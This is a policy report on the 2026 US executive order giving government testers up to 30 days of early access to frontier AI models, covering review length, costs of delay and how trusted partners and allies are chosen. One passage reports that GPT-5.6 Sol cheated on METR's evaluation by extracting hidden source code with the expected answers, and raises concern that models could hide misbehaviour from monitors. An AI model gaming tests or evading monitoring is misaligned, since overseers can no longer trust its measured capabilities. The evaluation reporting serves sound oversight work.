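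CAISI's advantage is its access to American national security agencies, which can judge, for instance, whether a model has learned classified information. Developers can also work with these agencies directly. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic has since deployed it on Claude, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

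CAISI hasn't always been able to use this advantage. Gold reports that the White House had CAISI delete its May announcement of new testing agreements, and that officials then barred it from meetings with other agencies. Some in the administration would prefer to route testing through the NSA. Others object that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. UK AISI has close links with Britain's security agencies, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

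Changes of leadership have made CAISI's work harder. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has filled in since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. This could give the testers more influence over decisions, but if those officials had less time for testing, the loss would be significant for a centre of about 30 people.

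More money would help, and the amounts proposed in Congress vary widely. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, Transformer reports, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July. In June, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. That bill would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The Federation of American Scientists memo expected cyber evaluations alone to cost at least $20 million a year, and CAISI also has to test for biological and other risks.

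## How long the review lasts and when the clock starts

Testers with good access to a model still need time to run their tests. Executive Order 14409 gives the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days. Less than two weeks before President Trump signed the order, the White House was planning on 90 days.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft, which Trump had planned to sign on 21 May 2026, gave the government access for "up to 90 days". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Some of the AI companies in the talks wanted 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

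Trump postponed the signing that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, David Sacks had argued to him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the other reported opponents and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

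The version Trump signed on 2 June specified 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that Politico called this the industry's "latest victory". The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only one other notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult. The texts better fit the description given by BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, who called the result a "minor win" because the government would still define covered models and help to choose trusted partners.

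None of these accounts explains why a review should take 14, 30 or 90 days. The numbers look more like bargaining positions than estimates of how long the testing takes.

### What the 30 days lead up to

The order, as the White House published it, lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be well before the public does.

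Many summaries give a different end point, public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes 30 days of "pre-public access", and CBS News describes previews before release to the public. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, has "public release" in its opening summary, but its fuller account puts trusted partners first and says the wait for everyone else can exceed 30 days. Axios described the May draft as requiring "at least 90 days before public release". That also turns a maximum into a minimum, though Axios's sources may have had an earlier version.

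The timeline below shows how much this matters. It assumes a developer gives officials the model on day 0 and partners use it for 13 days before public release, as happened with GPT-5.6.

| Day | The order's text: 30 days end at release to partners | The common summary: 30 days end at public release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government gets the model | Government gets the model |
| 17 | Government still has the model to itself | Partners get the model |
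| 30 | Partners get the model | Public gets the model |
| 43 | Public gets the model | – |

Under the order's text, officials have 13 more days before partners join them, and the public waits 13 days longer. The order limits the government's period but not the partners', and a longer partner phase would widen the gap. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for 63 days, which would put public release at day 93 on this timeline. For a developer that launches to partners and the public on the same day, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two readings have the same result.

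The wording leaves other gaps. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days. The order counts back from the date the developer *plans* to release the model and doesn't specify whether officials keep their access if that date slips. The 30 days also apply only to covered frontier models, so the NSA director presumably has to make that designation first. The order sets no deadline for the designation, so a developer that asked late could have to wait for it and then for the review.

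The unpublished August framework may settle some of this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers submit a model up to 30 days "before release", but does not specify to whom the model is released.

### How much testing fits into 30 days

The best-known official figure for how long a review should last is at least 20 business days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives this as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it should give evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

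The American maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it just meets the European example of 20 working days if no holiday falls in it. Fourteen days contain 10 weekdays, half the European figure, and 90 days contain about 64.

The European figure applies to a developer's own evaluators and to independent ones, and it doesn't create a waiting period for the regulator. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the day they put it on the market. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim one and the office believes they are acting in good faith.

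Outside testers often get much less than 20 business days. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that UK AISI and Apollo, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, mostly using existing tools and public benchmarks. Testers with 20 business days or more can build tests for the particular model, rerun the ones that failed and repeat others often enough to trust the statistics.

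Charnock and colleagues base this on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not give similar teams the same model for different lengths of time, so their evidence that more time helps is stronger than their evidence for any particular number of days. They also say the European code requires 20 days, but the code gives that figure only as an example.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can go wrong in a single evaluation. METR (2026), a research non-profit, received the final version of the model and tried to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended almost entirely on what it did with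 the cheating:

- about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure;
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success;
- 71 hours if it left those attempts out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It doesn't say how long it had the model or attribute the problem to a deadline. But a short review leaves little time to repair tasks and run them again.

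METR also worried that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from monitoring. It said a traditional test before launch cannot rule this out because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Extending a review from 14 days to 90 would not solve this problem without that access.

A standing framework could let testers get more done in 30 days than they do now. Testers who know that models are coming can build their tests, arrange logins and settle confidentiality terms between launches, instead of spending the first week of each review on these tasks.

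### How finished the model should be

Nolan reports that officials told developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development). UK AISI's better results with a newer version of Mythos Preview support this preference. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the April version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received, was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. Officials who had tested only the checkpoint would have underestimated the version those partners received.

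If the review starts when the model is nearly ready, the developer also has little time to act on what testers find. If they find a serious flaw on day 25 of 30, the developer must either rush a fix or launch late.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes a compromise in the company's own biological and chemical testing. Anthropic ran its expert trials on an earlier version of the model without harmlessness training, and its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final Mythos 5. In one expert trial, five teams of three people worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. In another, seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked on a new chemical agent. Outside experts graded the results. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

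Trials with human experts take a long time to organise and grade, so waiting for the final model would be impractical. Government testers could begin the slow tests on an early version, then use the 30 days to repeat the quick ones on a version close to launch. But the developer would have to hand over the model twice and protect it in government hands for longer.

### Merger review as a precedent

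American merger law already has a 30-day government clock. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, one of which then reviews the deal. For most deals it works like this:

1. The companies file their forms, and the 30-day waiting period begins once the filings are complete. They may not close the deal during it.
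2. The companies can ask for early termination, which lets them close sooner if the agencies have no concerns.
3. If the reviewing agency wants to know more, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the period ends. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and complying often takes months.
4. If the agencies do nothing, the period expires and the companies may close. An agency that wants to stop the deal has to go to court.

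Much of this would suit an early-access framework. The clock could start once the developer has supplied working access, the agreed versions of the model and the documents testers need. Officials could abuse this rule by repeatedly calling a submission incomplete. To prevent that, the framework could give them a deadline, such as three business days, to list everything missing, and start the clock automatically if they missed it. The NSA should decide whether the model is covered within the same period, since that decision depends on similar tests.

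The clock should pause if the developer's servers fail or the developer withdraws access, so that testers don't lose days to problems they didn't cause. It should keep running if the agency is short of staff or computers. Otherwise the agency's own shortages could extend the review beyond 30 days.

#### Changes during the review

An AI developer will almost certainly keep changing its model during a review, whereas merging companies only sometimes change their deal. If no change restarts the clock, the developer could submit a weak version and launch a stronger one. But restarting the clock after every change would give the developer a reason not to fix flaws, including ones that government testers have just found.

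The European code has a better rule. When a deliberate change materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The European Commission lists further training, new tools and more computing per task as examples of changes that could do this. The code also sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must have no materially different risks and must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

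An early-access framework could use a similar test. A new filter that makes a model refuse more harmful requests would need only a quick check that it works. If a change raised the model's hacking scores, testers would get more time, perhaps a week to test those skills alone, but the full 30 days would not restart.

Security repairs need an exemption. Hayes and colleagues point out that if a developer plans to fix a known flaw in its next model, a 30-day hold could leave customers with the flaw for another month after the fix is ready. They expect this to hurt small companies most, because those companies would have to divert engineers to build workarounds. Developers could avoid some of this harm by also fixing the current model, but that isn't always possible when the improvement comes from new training.

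#### Ending early, extending and missing the deadline

Ending the review early makes even more sense here than in a merger. Under the order's text, trusted partners get the model only after the government's period ends. If testers finish on day 12, ending the review then could let hospitals and banks start finding flaws in their own systems 18 days sooner. Some officials might want the rest of the month to protect government systems, which was reportedly one motive for keeping Fable offline in June. A framework should require them to give that reason separately, so that the developer knows whether its model has a problem.

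The order has no procedure for extending the 30 days. A framework that allowed extensions should reserve them for specific findings, such as a jailbreak that testers have reproduced but not yet measured. One named official could approve a single extension in writing, with a limit of perhaps 14 days. Without a limit, extensions could easily bring the review back to the 90 days that the White House gave up.

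If officials miss the deadline, a framework can let the launch go ahead, hold it until they answer, or send the matter to someone more senior. Holding the launch would reward an agency for being slow and would amount to the preclearance that the order disclaims. Letting it go ahead, as merger law does, puts the pressure on officials to finish. If testers believe a model is dangerous, automatically referring it to a senior official a few days before the deadline would reduce the risk that it launches because officials overlooked it.

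Developers would also want written confirmation that the review had ended. Anthropic had received no formal objection when it launched Fable, but the Commerce Department's order arrived three days later. A dated notice would at least give a company something to show its customers and investors, even if officials kept the power to act later.

### Where the merger comparison fails

Unlike merger review, which is compulsory and carries fines for companies that close a deal too soon, the AI order is voluntary and has no penalty for launching on day 10. Its time limit is therefore mainly a promise by the government about its own behaviour, and the order gives companies no right to enforce that promise.

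The second request would also work badly for frontier models. Companies can often keep a merger agreement in force for a year while they produce documents. A frontier model may no longer be at the frontier after four months, so an open-ended demand for information could destroy most of its commercial value even if no one decided to block it. An extension therefore needs a fixed length.

Merger agencies also apply a legal standard of whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, and they have decades of court decisions interpreting it. Testers who finish a 30-day review of a model have no comparable public standard for what counts as too dangerous. A deadline can force officials to decide, but without such a standard their decisions may be inconsistent from one model to the next.

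Mistakes in merger review and model review also have different consequences. An agency can challenge a merger after it closes, though separating the companies is difficult. A developer can withdraw a closed model in minutes, as Anthropic did, but that doesn't undo any harm attackers have already done with it. The risk of such harm could justify a longer wait for some models than the commercial costs alone would suggest.

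### What a delay costs developers

In the passage that Willison quotes, Dean Ball argues against delay because a developer recoups a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Ball gives no figures there, but suppose a model is ready on day 0, a rival will match it on day 120, and the developer earns the same amount each day until then. A 30-day delay would shorten the lead to 90 days and cost the developer a quarter of those earnings.

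The loss is much smaller if the government tests the model while the developer is still testing it. If 21 of the 30 days overlap with testing the developer would have done anyway, the review delays the launch by nine days, or 7.5% of the lead. The table gives the same calculation for all three proposals.

| Government review | Lead lost with no overlap | Lead lost if up to 21 days overlap |
|---|---|---|
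| 14 days | 14 days (12%) | None |
| 30 days | 30 days (25%) | 9 days (7.5%) |
| 90 days | 90 days (75%) | 69 days (57.5%) |

A 90-day review would be ruinous under these assumptions, even with the overlap, which helps explain why the industry fought the May draft. How much the difference between 14 and 30 days matters depends mostly on when the review starts.

Overlapping the review with the developer's own testing conflicts with the request for models that are close to launch. A developer that hands over a finished model has no testing left to do, so the full 30 days become delay. Axios reported that the framework limits employees' access to models during the review, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company might have to stop much of its testing while the government did its own. But the phrase could just as well mean government employees, and developers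 would need to know which before they planned a launch.

The review delays the public launch by nine days, and the phase in which only partners have the model adds 13 more. The total delay of 22 days is 18% of the lead. Partners may pay for access, so the developer wouldn't lose all of its income for those 13 days. But in Willison's extract, Ball also points out that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve the 100 or so companies the government allows. This objection is much stronger against a partner phase with no end date than against a few weeks of testing, where it is weak.

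The example probably overstates the cost, because it assumes that the rival doesn't have to wait. If both companies go through a 30-day review, the first launches on day 30 and the second on day 150, so the first keeps its 120-day lead. It receives its money a month later, which is a real cost but much less than a quarter of its earnings. The full loss occurs when the rival is outside the framework, as open-weight and Chinese developers are. It also occurs when officials stop one company and leave the others alone, as they did with Fable for 19 days.

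Hayes and colleagues expect that a delay would similarly leave most businesses that use these models in the same competitive position, since they would all wait together. The exceptions are companies with a competitor that gets trusted-partner access, and those that urgently need a particular feature or fix. They advise businesses not to promise customers anything that depends on having a new model the day it is released.

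### How many reviews would run at once

Longer reviews also mean more models under review at the same time. The average number equals launches per year multiplied by the days each review takes, divided by 365. At 30 launches a year, that is about 1.2 models for 14-day reviews, about 2.5 for 30-day reviews, and about 7.4 for 90-day reviews.

Thirty launches is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Ten developers with three qualifying launches each would reach that number. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations for the most advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists memo projects up to thirty cyber evaluations at first.

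Some periods would be busier than the average. If the 30 launches came at random times, officials would have five or more models under review on roughly 38 days a year. Real launches probably cluster more than that, because developers respond to each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. If each had gone through a 30-day review ending at its launch, the two reviews would have overlapped for 28 days.

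Lengthening the review would not increase the total staff time available for testing. An office of 30 people, about the size of CAISI, facing 30 launches a year has one person-year for each model whether a review lasts 14 days or 90. On average, it could put about 12 people on each model at a time with 30-day reviews and about four with 90-day reviews. The longer period helps with work that can't be hurried, such as trials with human experts or long computer runs, and makes busy weeks easier to manage. But with 90-day reviews, the government has to guard three times as many unreleased models at once as with 30-day reviews.

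If testers need more hours for each model, the government has to hire more testers or review fewer launches. Using the lighter European route for minor updates would help. If 10 of the 30 launches needed only a five-day check and the other 20 got the full 30 days, the average number of models under review at once would fall from 2.5 to about 1.8, and testers could spend the saved time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

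## Which organisations and foreign governments get early access

Executive Order 14409 lets officials help a developer choose the "trusted partners" that get a covered model before the public does, but it sets no specific eligibility criteria for them.

### Why defenders might go first

Differential access means giving defenders of computer systems better AI tools than attackers, or the same tools sooner. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo by Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that attackers may adopt AI faster because they have fewer rules to follow. Utilities, hospitals and government agencies may be especially slow because they lack money and expertise. If so, releasing a model to everyone on the same day helps attackers more than defenders.

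The memo recommends different access for different levels of risk:

- **Promote access:** anyone can use lower-risk capabilities, and developers encourage important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage access:** developers control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give priority to chosen defenders.
- **Deny by default:** only select defenders get capabilities comparable to those of a nation-state's hackers.

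A developer would choose defenders by rating how securely each could use the model and how much society or other people's security depends on that defender. A defender can easily rate high on one and low on the other. A rural hospital, for example, is vital to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model safely.

Approved defenders can also have a lead in capability rather than time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, again the version with fewer safeguards, on the same day in November as Fable 5.2, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved defenders therefore got no extra days, but they got a tool for security work that Fable, the public version, may refuse to do. This advantage can continue after launch day, until someone bypasses Fable's safeguards or a comparable model appears without them.

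### What a lead is worth when repairs are slow

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The company said progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Adding partners that can find vulnerabilities but not fix them would mostly increase the backlog.

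Suppose defenders get a model before attackers do and find a flaw within five days, while attackers need 10 days with the model to find the same flaw and build an attack. The table shows how many days each system would remain open to attack. The repair times are invented, but the 13- and 63-day leads match the restricted periods for GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview.

| System | No lead | 13-day lead | 30-day lead | 63-day lead |
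|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web service, repaired in 10 days | 5 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office software, repaired in 60 days | 55 days | 42 days | 25 days | 0 |
| Power-plant controls, repaired in 180 days | 175 days | 162 days | 145 days | 112 days |

Even when a repair takes longer than the lead, each day of lead removes a day of exposure. Cutting the power plant's exposure from 175 days to 112 prevents about a third of the attacks if they come at random times, but if attackers strike as soon as they can, the lead only postpones the attack. The plant could still use the time to disconnect equipment from the internet or watch it more closely.

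Giving some organisations early access can also hurt those that are slow to install patches. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, without needing the restricted model. Quick repairs by one group of partners may therefore expose everyone who hasn't installed them. This is a good reason for partners to coordinate the timing of patches, and for slow operators to get a warning first.

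### How developers have chosen partners

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. The roughly 150 organisations added in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them but said they included companies and non-profits whose code many others use.

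Some members have identified themselves. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the American bank Fifth Third had been "invited to join". Inviting members is quick and lets a developer approach organisations it already trusts, but other banks don't know why they weren't invited.

Anthropic has since moved towards letting organisations apply for access. One route to Mythos 5.2 is the three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October. TrustList lists two others, a Life Sciences Verification Program and, for enterprise customers, Claude Security. There is no route for general office or software work. Approved organisations pay the same for the restricted Mythos as for Fable, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

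OpenAI described its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April. The company's principle is that advanced tools should be widely available to defenders, but that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Of the 17 participants OpenAI named, eight were large financial companies, such as Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, and nine were technology or security companies. The list included no hospital, power company or water utility.

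OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to its Cybersecurity Grant Program. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Trail of Bits, which researches vulnerabilities. Supporting such companies could protect many small organisations that use the code these companies help secure, even if they never use the model themselves.

OpenAI now takes applications for a programme called Daybreak. *Request Daybreak Access* invites enterprise customers and security practitioners to provide identification and explain their professional use. Applicants must complete the form accurately and answer further questions before and after they get access. The form asks whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one. OpenAI doesn't expect these checks to stop all misuse, and keeps its other safeguards in place.

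### The government's part in the choice

Officials became more involved over the summer. They cleared the roughly 20 partners for GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak need government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC's sources were two people familiar with the matter.

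The White House calls participation voluntary. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* repeated the position taken on GPT-5.6 that companies decide when and how widely to release. This doesn't clearly contradict CNBC's sources, because a company could decide how many partners to have while officials decided which ones were acceptable.

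The administration has not published its list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Nvidia, one of OpenAI's 17 named participants, was among the companies at the August meeting about the framework. It could therefore learn about the rules directly, while a hospital that wanted to apply had no published rules to consult.

### What Aspen Digital's five questions would require

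Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital want a public framework to answer five questions. The table gives their answers and what each would probably mean for an applicant.

| Question | Aspen Digital's answer | What an applicant would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology is well placed to reveal important flaws | Show who depends on its services or software |
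| What do participants owe? | Secure handling, structured testing, timely sharing of lessons and coordination with peers | Protect its accounts, write a test plan and assign someone to report findings |
| Who goes when? | Phases, so that repairs begin before the capabilities spread | Explain how quickly it can repair flaws, and perhaps wait |
| Who coordinates? | Existing bodies, such as industry councils, the federal agencies responsible for each sector, and groups convened by NIST | Work with one of these bodies as well as the developer |
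| Who defines the rules? | Clear terms on use, misuse, enforcement and penalties | Accept the terms, and lose access or face another penalty for breaking them |

The last answer covers what the rules should contain but not who should write them. This is a large gap, because a developer, an industry council and a security agency would probably write different rules.

The paper doesn't specify an order for the phases either. A sensible order would begin with the makers of widely used software, since they can write patches that protect all their users. Cloud companies and security providers could follow, because each can apply fixes for many customers. Organisations that only run other people's software could come next, with enough time to install the patches and check their settings.

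Regulated companies that get early access could find it hard to meet their security duties. ISMS.online's *White House AI Collaboration Scheme Should Inspire Broader AI Supply Chain Introspection* points out that banks, hospitals and utilities must enforce strict security throughout their supply chains, but that it's unclear how they can demand the same from AI companies. A bank might qualify as a trusted partner but still struggle to convince its regulator that an unreleased model was safe to connect to its systems.

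The work also costs money. Aspen Digital notes that finding flaws faster means operators have to pay for repairs sooner, and that developers have to pay for extra oversight and security. A utility with a fixed budget could reasonably hesitate to look for 200 flaws if it can afford to fix only 20.

### Function-based criteria from NIST

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's October memo for the Federation of American Scientists does name a rule-writer. It would have NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does instead of a list of approved names. The public and industry could comment on a draft first. The memo suggests four criteria:

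1. **Mission.** The applicant has made significant contributions to a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific job for the model. A power company might propose scanning the software that controls its substations.
2. **Security capacity.** It can protect its access. It would presumably have to show secure logins, trained staff and a way to detect intruders.
3. **Public benefit.** The security benefit to critical infrastructure matches the commercial advantage the applicant would gain. It would have to estimate both.
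4. **Accountability.** It takes responsibility for overseeing and logging how it uses the model.

Doing business with the developer would not disqualify an applicant, but could not be the reason for choosing it. Officials would re-evaluate partners periodically.

The memo's precedent is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021. CISA never published clear criteria for joining, and the first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's advisory committee later told it to clarify how organisations could join. The case shows that unclear entry rules cause complaints, but it doesn't prove that better rules would have changed the membership.

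The public-benefit criterion is the weakest of the four because the memo gives no way to measure either the public benefit or the partner's commercial gain. A bank, for example, can't easily quantify the attacks it would avoid, and it has an incentive to understate its commercial gain. It would be easier to limit that gain directly by allowing partners to use the model only for security work and admitting competitors at the same time.

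The mission criterion is intended to open the system to start-ups, but it could favour established companies if officials interpret "contributions" to mean a long record. To avoid this, they could let a new company rely on its customers' importance or its staff's earlier work.

The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that writing the criteria would cost a one-time $2.5 million, including a drafting team of five to ten people, and that monitoring and revising them would cost less than $1 million a year. The estimate excludes judging applications, which could cost far more if even a fraction of the organisations that need such tools applied.

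### Competitors, small operators and political favour

Early access may give a partner an advantage that has little to do with security. A frontier model that finds security flaws can also write software and analyse documents, so a bank with early access could build new products before its competitors. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner in April, about two months before reports of Fifth Third's invitation. Neither bank necessarily gained customers as a result, but regulators would be right to worry if such gaps in access became routine.

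Admission alone may not help small operators. A water utility with one computer technician can't work out which of hundreds of reported flaws are real and repair them without interrupting the supply. It would probably also fail the security-capacity criterion, which protects the model from theft but can exclude organisations that may badly need help.

It is often best to give access to a security provider that works for the utility. One qualified provider could search the equipment used by 50 small utilities, and developers would have only one new organisation to check. IAPS includes managed security providers, which run defences for many customers, among the defenders that developers should support. It also recommends grants, training and technical help for state and local governments and critical infrastructure, and free defensive services like those CISA already offers.

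Political favouritism is harder to deal with because the people who benefit may also control the list. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model but lets through a competitor's, perhaps from a company in which his family has invested.

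These examples are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is a left-leaning critic of the administration. But Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar concern. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he calls the order an imperfect step in the right direction but warns that officials could use their discretion over trusted partners against companies they are in conflict with.

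Published criteria would make the abuse in the party example much harder. Neither committee runs a power grid or a payment system, so both would probably fail the mission criterion. If officials made an exception because campaigns are targets for foreign hackers, it would have to apply to both committees. An administration could still cheat, but it would have to misapply a written rule instead of adding a name to a private list.

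### Applications, reasons and appeals

An open application process would help organisations that developers don't already know. It works best between launches, because an organisation could qualify once, renew each year and be ready when the next model is released. This is easier under a standing framework than when officials assemble a new list for every launch.

When officials refuse an applicant, they should say which criterion it failed and what it could change. They could do this without revealing classified information. For example, they could tell a small company that its accounts lack hardware security keys, so that it knows what to buy, instead of saying only that it was "not selected at this time". If the reason was secret intelligence about an applicant's owners, a reviewer with a security clearance could check it.

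Appeals have to be fast to be useful. GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted 13 days, so an applicant that won an appeal after a month would already have the public model. A framework could require an answer within five working days from someone who didn't make the original decision. It could allow longer appeals between launches, when delays matter less.

Open applications also attract impostors. A criminal group could set up a convincing security company, and a hostile government could recruit someone at a real one. Developers therefore need to check identities, start new partners with limited access and watch how they use it. These checks take time and money, but developers need most of them for invited organisations too, since an employee of a well-known bank can also misuse a login.

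Excluded organisations could still benefit if partners had to report flaws in common software to its maker, since everyone who installed the resulting patch would be safer. Most small businesses would gain more from these patches than from early access.

### Whether allies should share access

Access for allies can mean letting a foreign government's testers examine a model, or letting foreign banks and utilities use it for defence. The second kind of access carries a greater risk of leaks.

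Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from ONCD and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The article also suggests that the two companies had not simply lost interest in voluntary British testing.

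A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic appears to have followed this policy with Mythos 5.1, which it kept from UK AISI and offered only to a set of US organisations. It said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

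The restriction may have been brief. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request by 11 October. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reversal is less well confirmed than the original request.

The administration's reason for delaying access is stronger for foreign operators than for British testers. Each new operator could leak the model or use it to find flaws in American systems, so it makes some sense to repair those systems first. UK AISI is a small, known group that has tested American models for years. Delaying its access also hurts the United States, because UK AISI has more staff than CAISI and has found vulnerabilities that developers then fixed.

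Giving foreign testers access still carries risks. Adding a second government creates more accounts to protect, and UK AISI's links to British intelligence could let people outside the institute learn what a model can do. American officials also can't discipline a foreign employee who mishandles that information. A written agreement on storage, staff and permitted uses would address much of the risk.

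A fixed American head start would be a reasonable compromise. If CAISI or the NSA had sole access to the model for the first 10 days of a 30-day review, British testers could use it for the remaining 20. That is about 14 working days, much more than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two teams could also divide the tests to avoid repeating work.

Anthropic's June expansion of access to Claude Mythos reached organisations in at least 14 named countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and Australia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Hale (2026) reported on 10 June, in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, that the telecommunications company BT had become the first British company to join the project publicly. Two days later, the Commerce Department suspended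 all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5.

By early July the controls were gone, and Anthropic and the administration were continuing with the Glasswing expansion. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, so a European bank would be unwise to build its defences around a tool it could lose at short notice.

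Sharing early access with allies has practical benefits for the United States. American and European companies use much of the same software, so when a French utility finds and reports a flaw, the fix can protect American companies too. Because banks are connected across borders, an attack on a foreign payment system could quickly affect American ones. If the United States refuses access, allies may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw but which may be weaker or carry other risks.

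Withholding access gives the US government leverage, for example in talks about trade or military spending, and officials may value this leverage more than foreign bug reports. But that leverage lasts only until an ally can find another supplier, and Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within a year.

### Five invented applicants

Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws, and five organisations want it before the public:

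- **Rural power cooperative:** it supplies 20,000 homes and has two computer staff, neither of them a security specialist.
- **Large bank:** it has hundreds of security staff and already buys the developer's products.
- **Security start-up:** its 12 employees protect regional hospitals and want to sell what the model finds.
- **Open-source maintainer:** one volunteer looks after a free program for compressing files that thousands of companies use.
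- **Allied central bank:** it runs its country's main payment system and has a strong security team.

The table applies the four proposed NIST criteria, but uses Aspen Digital's broader idea of eligibility for the maintainer. The last column gives an estimate of what would happen if developers and officials chose partners one at a time, as they did for much of 2026.

| Applicant | Published criteria | Case-by-case choice |
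|---|---|---|
| Rural power cooperative | Passes on mission but fails on security capacity; gets help through a qualified provider | Probably overlooked, unless someone is trying to add power companies |
| Large bank | Passes, if it uses the model only for security and its competitors can join too | Very likely admitted early |
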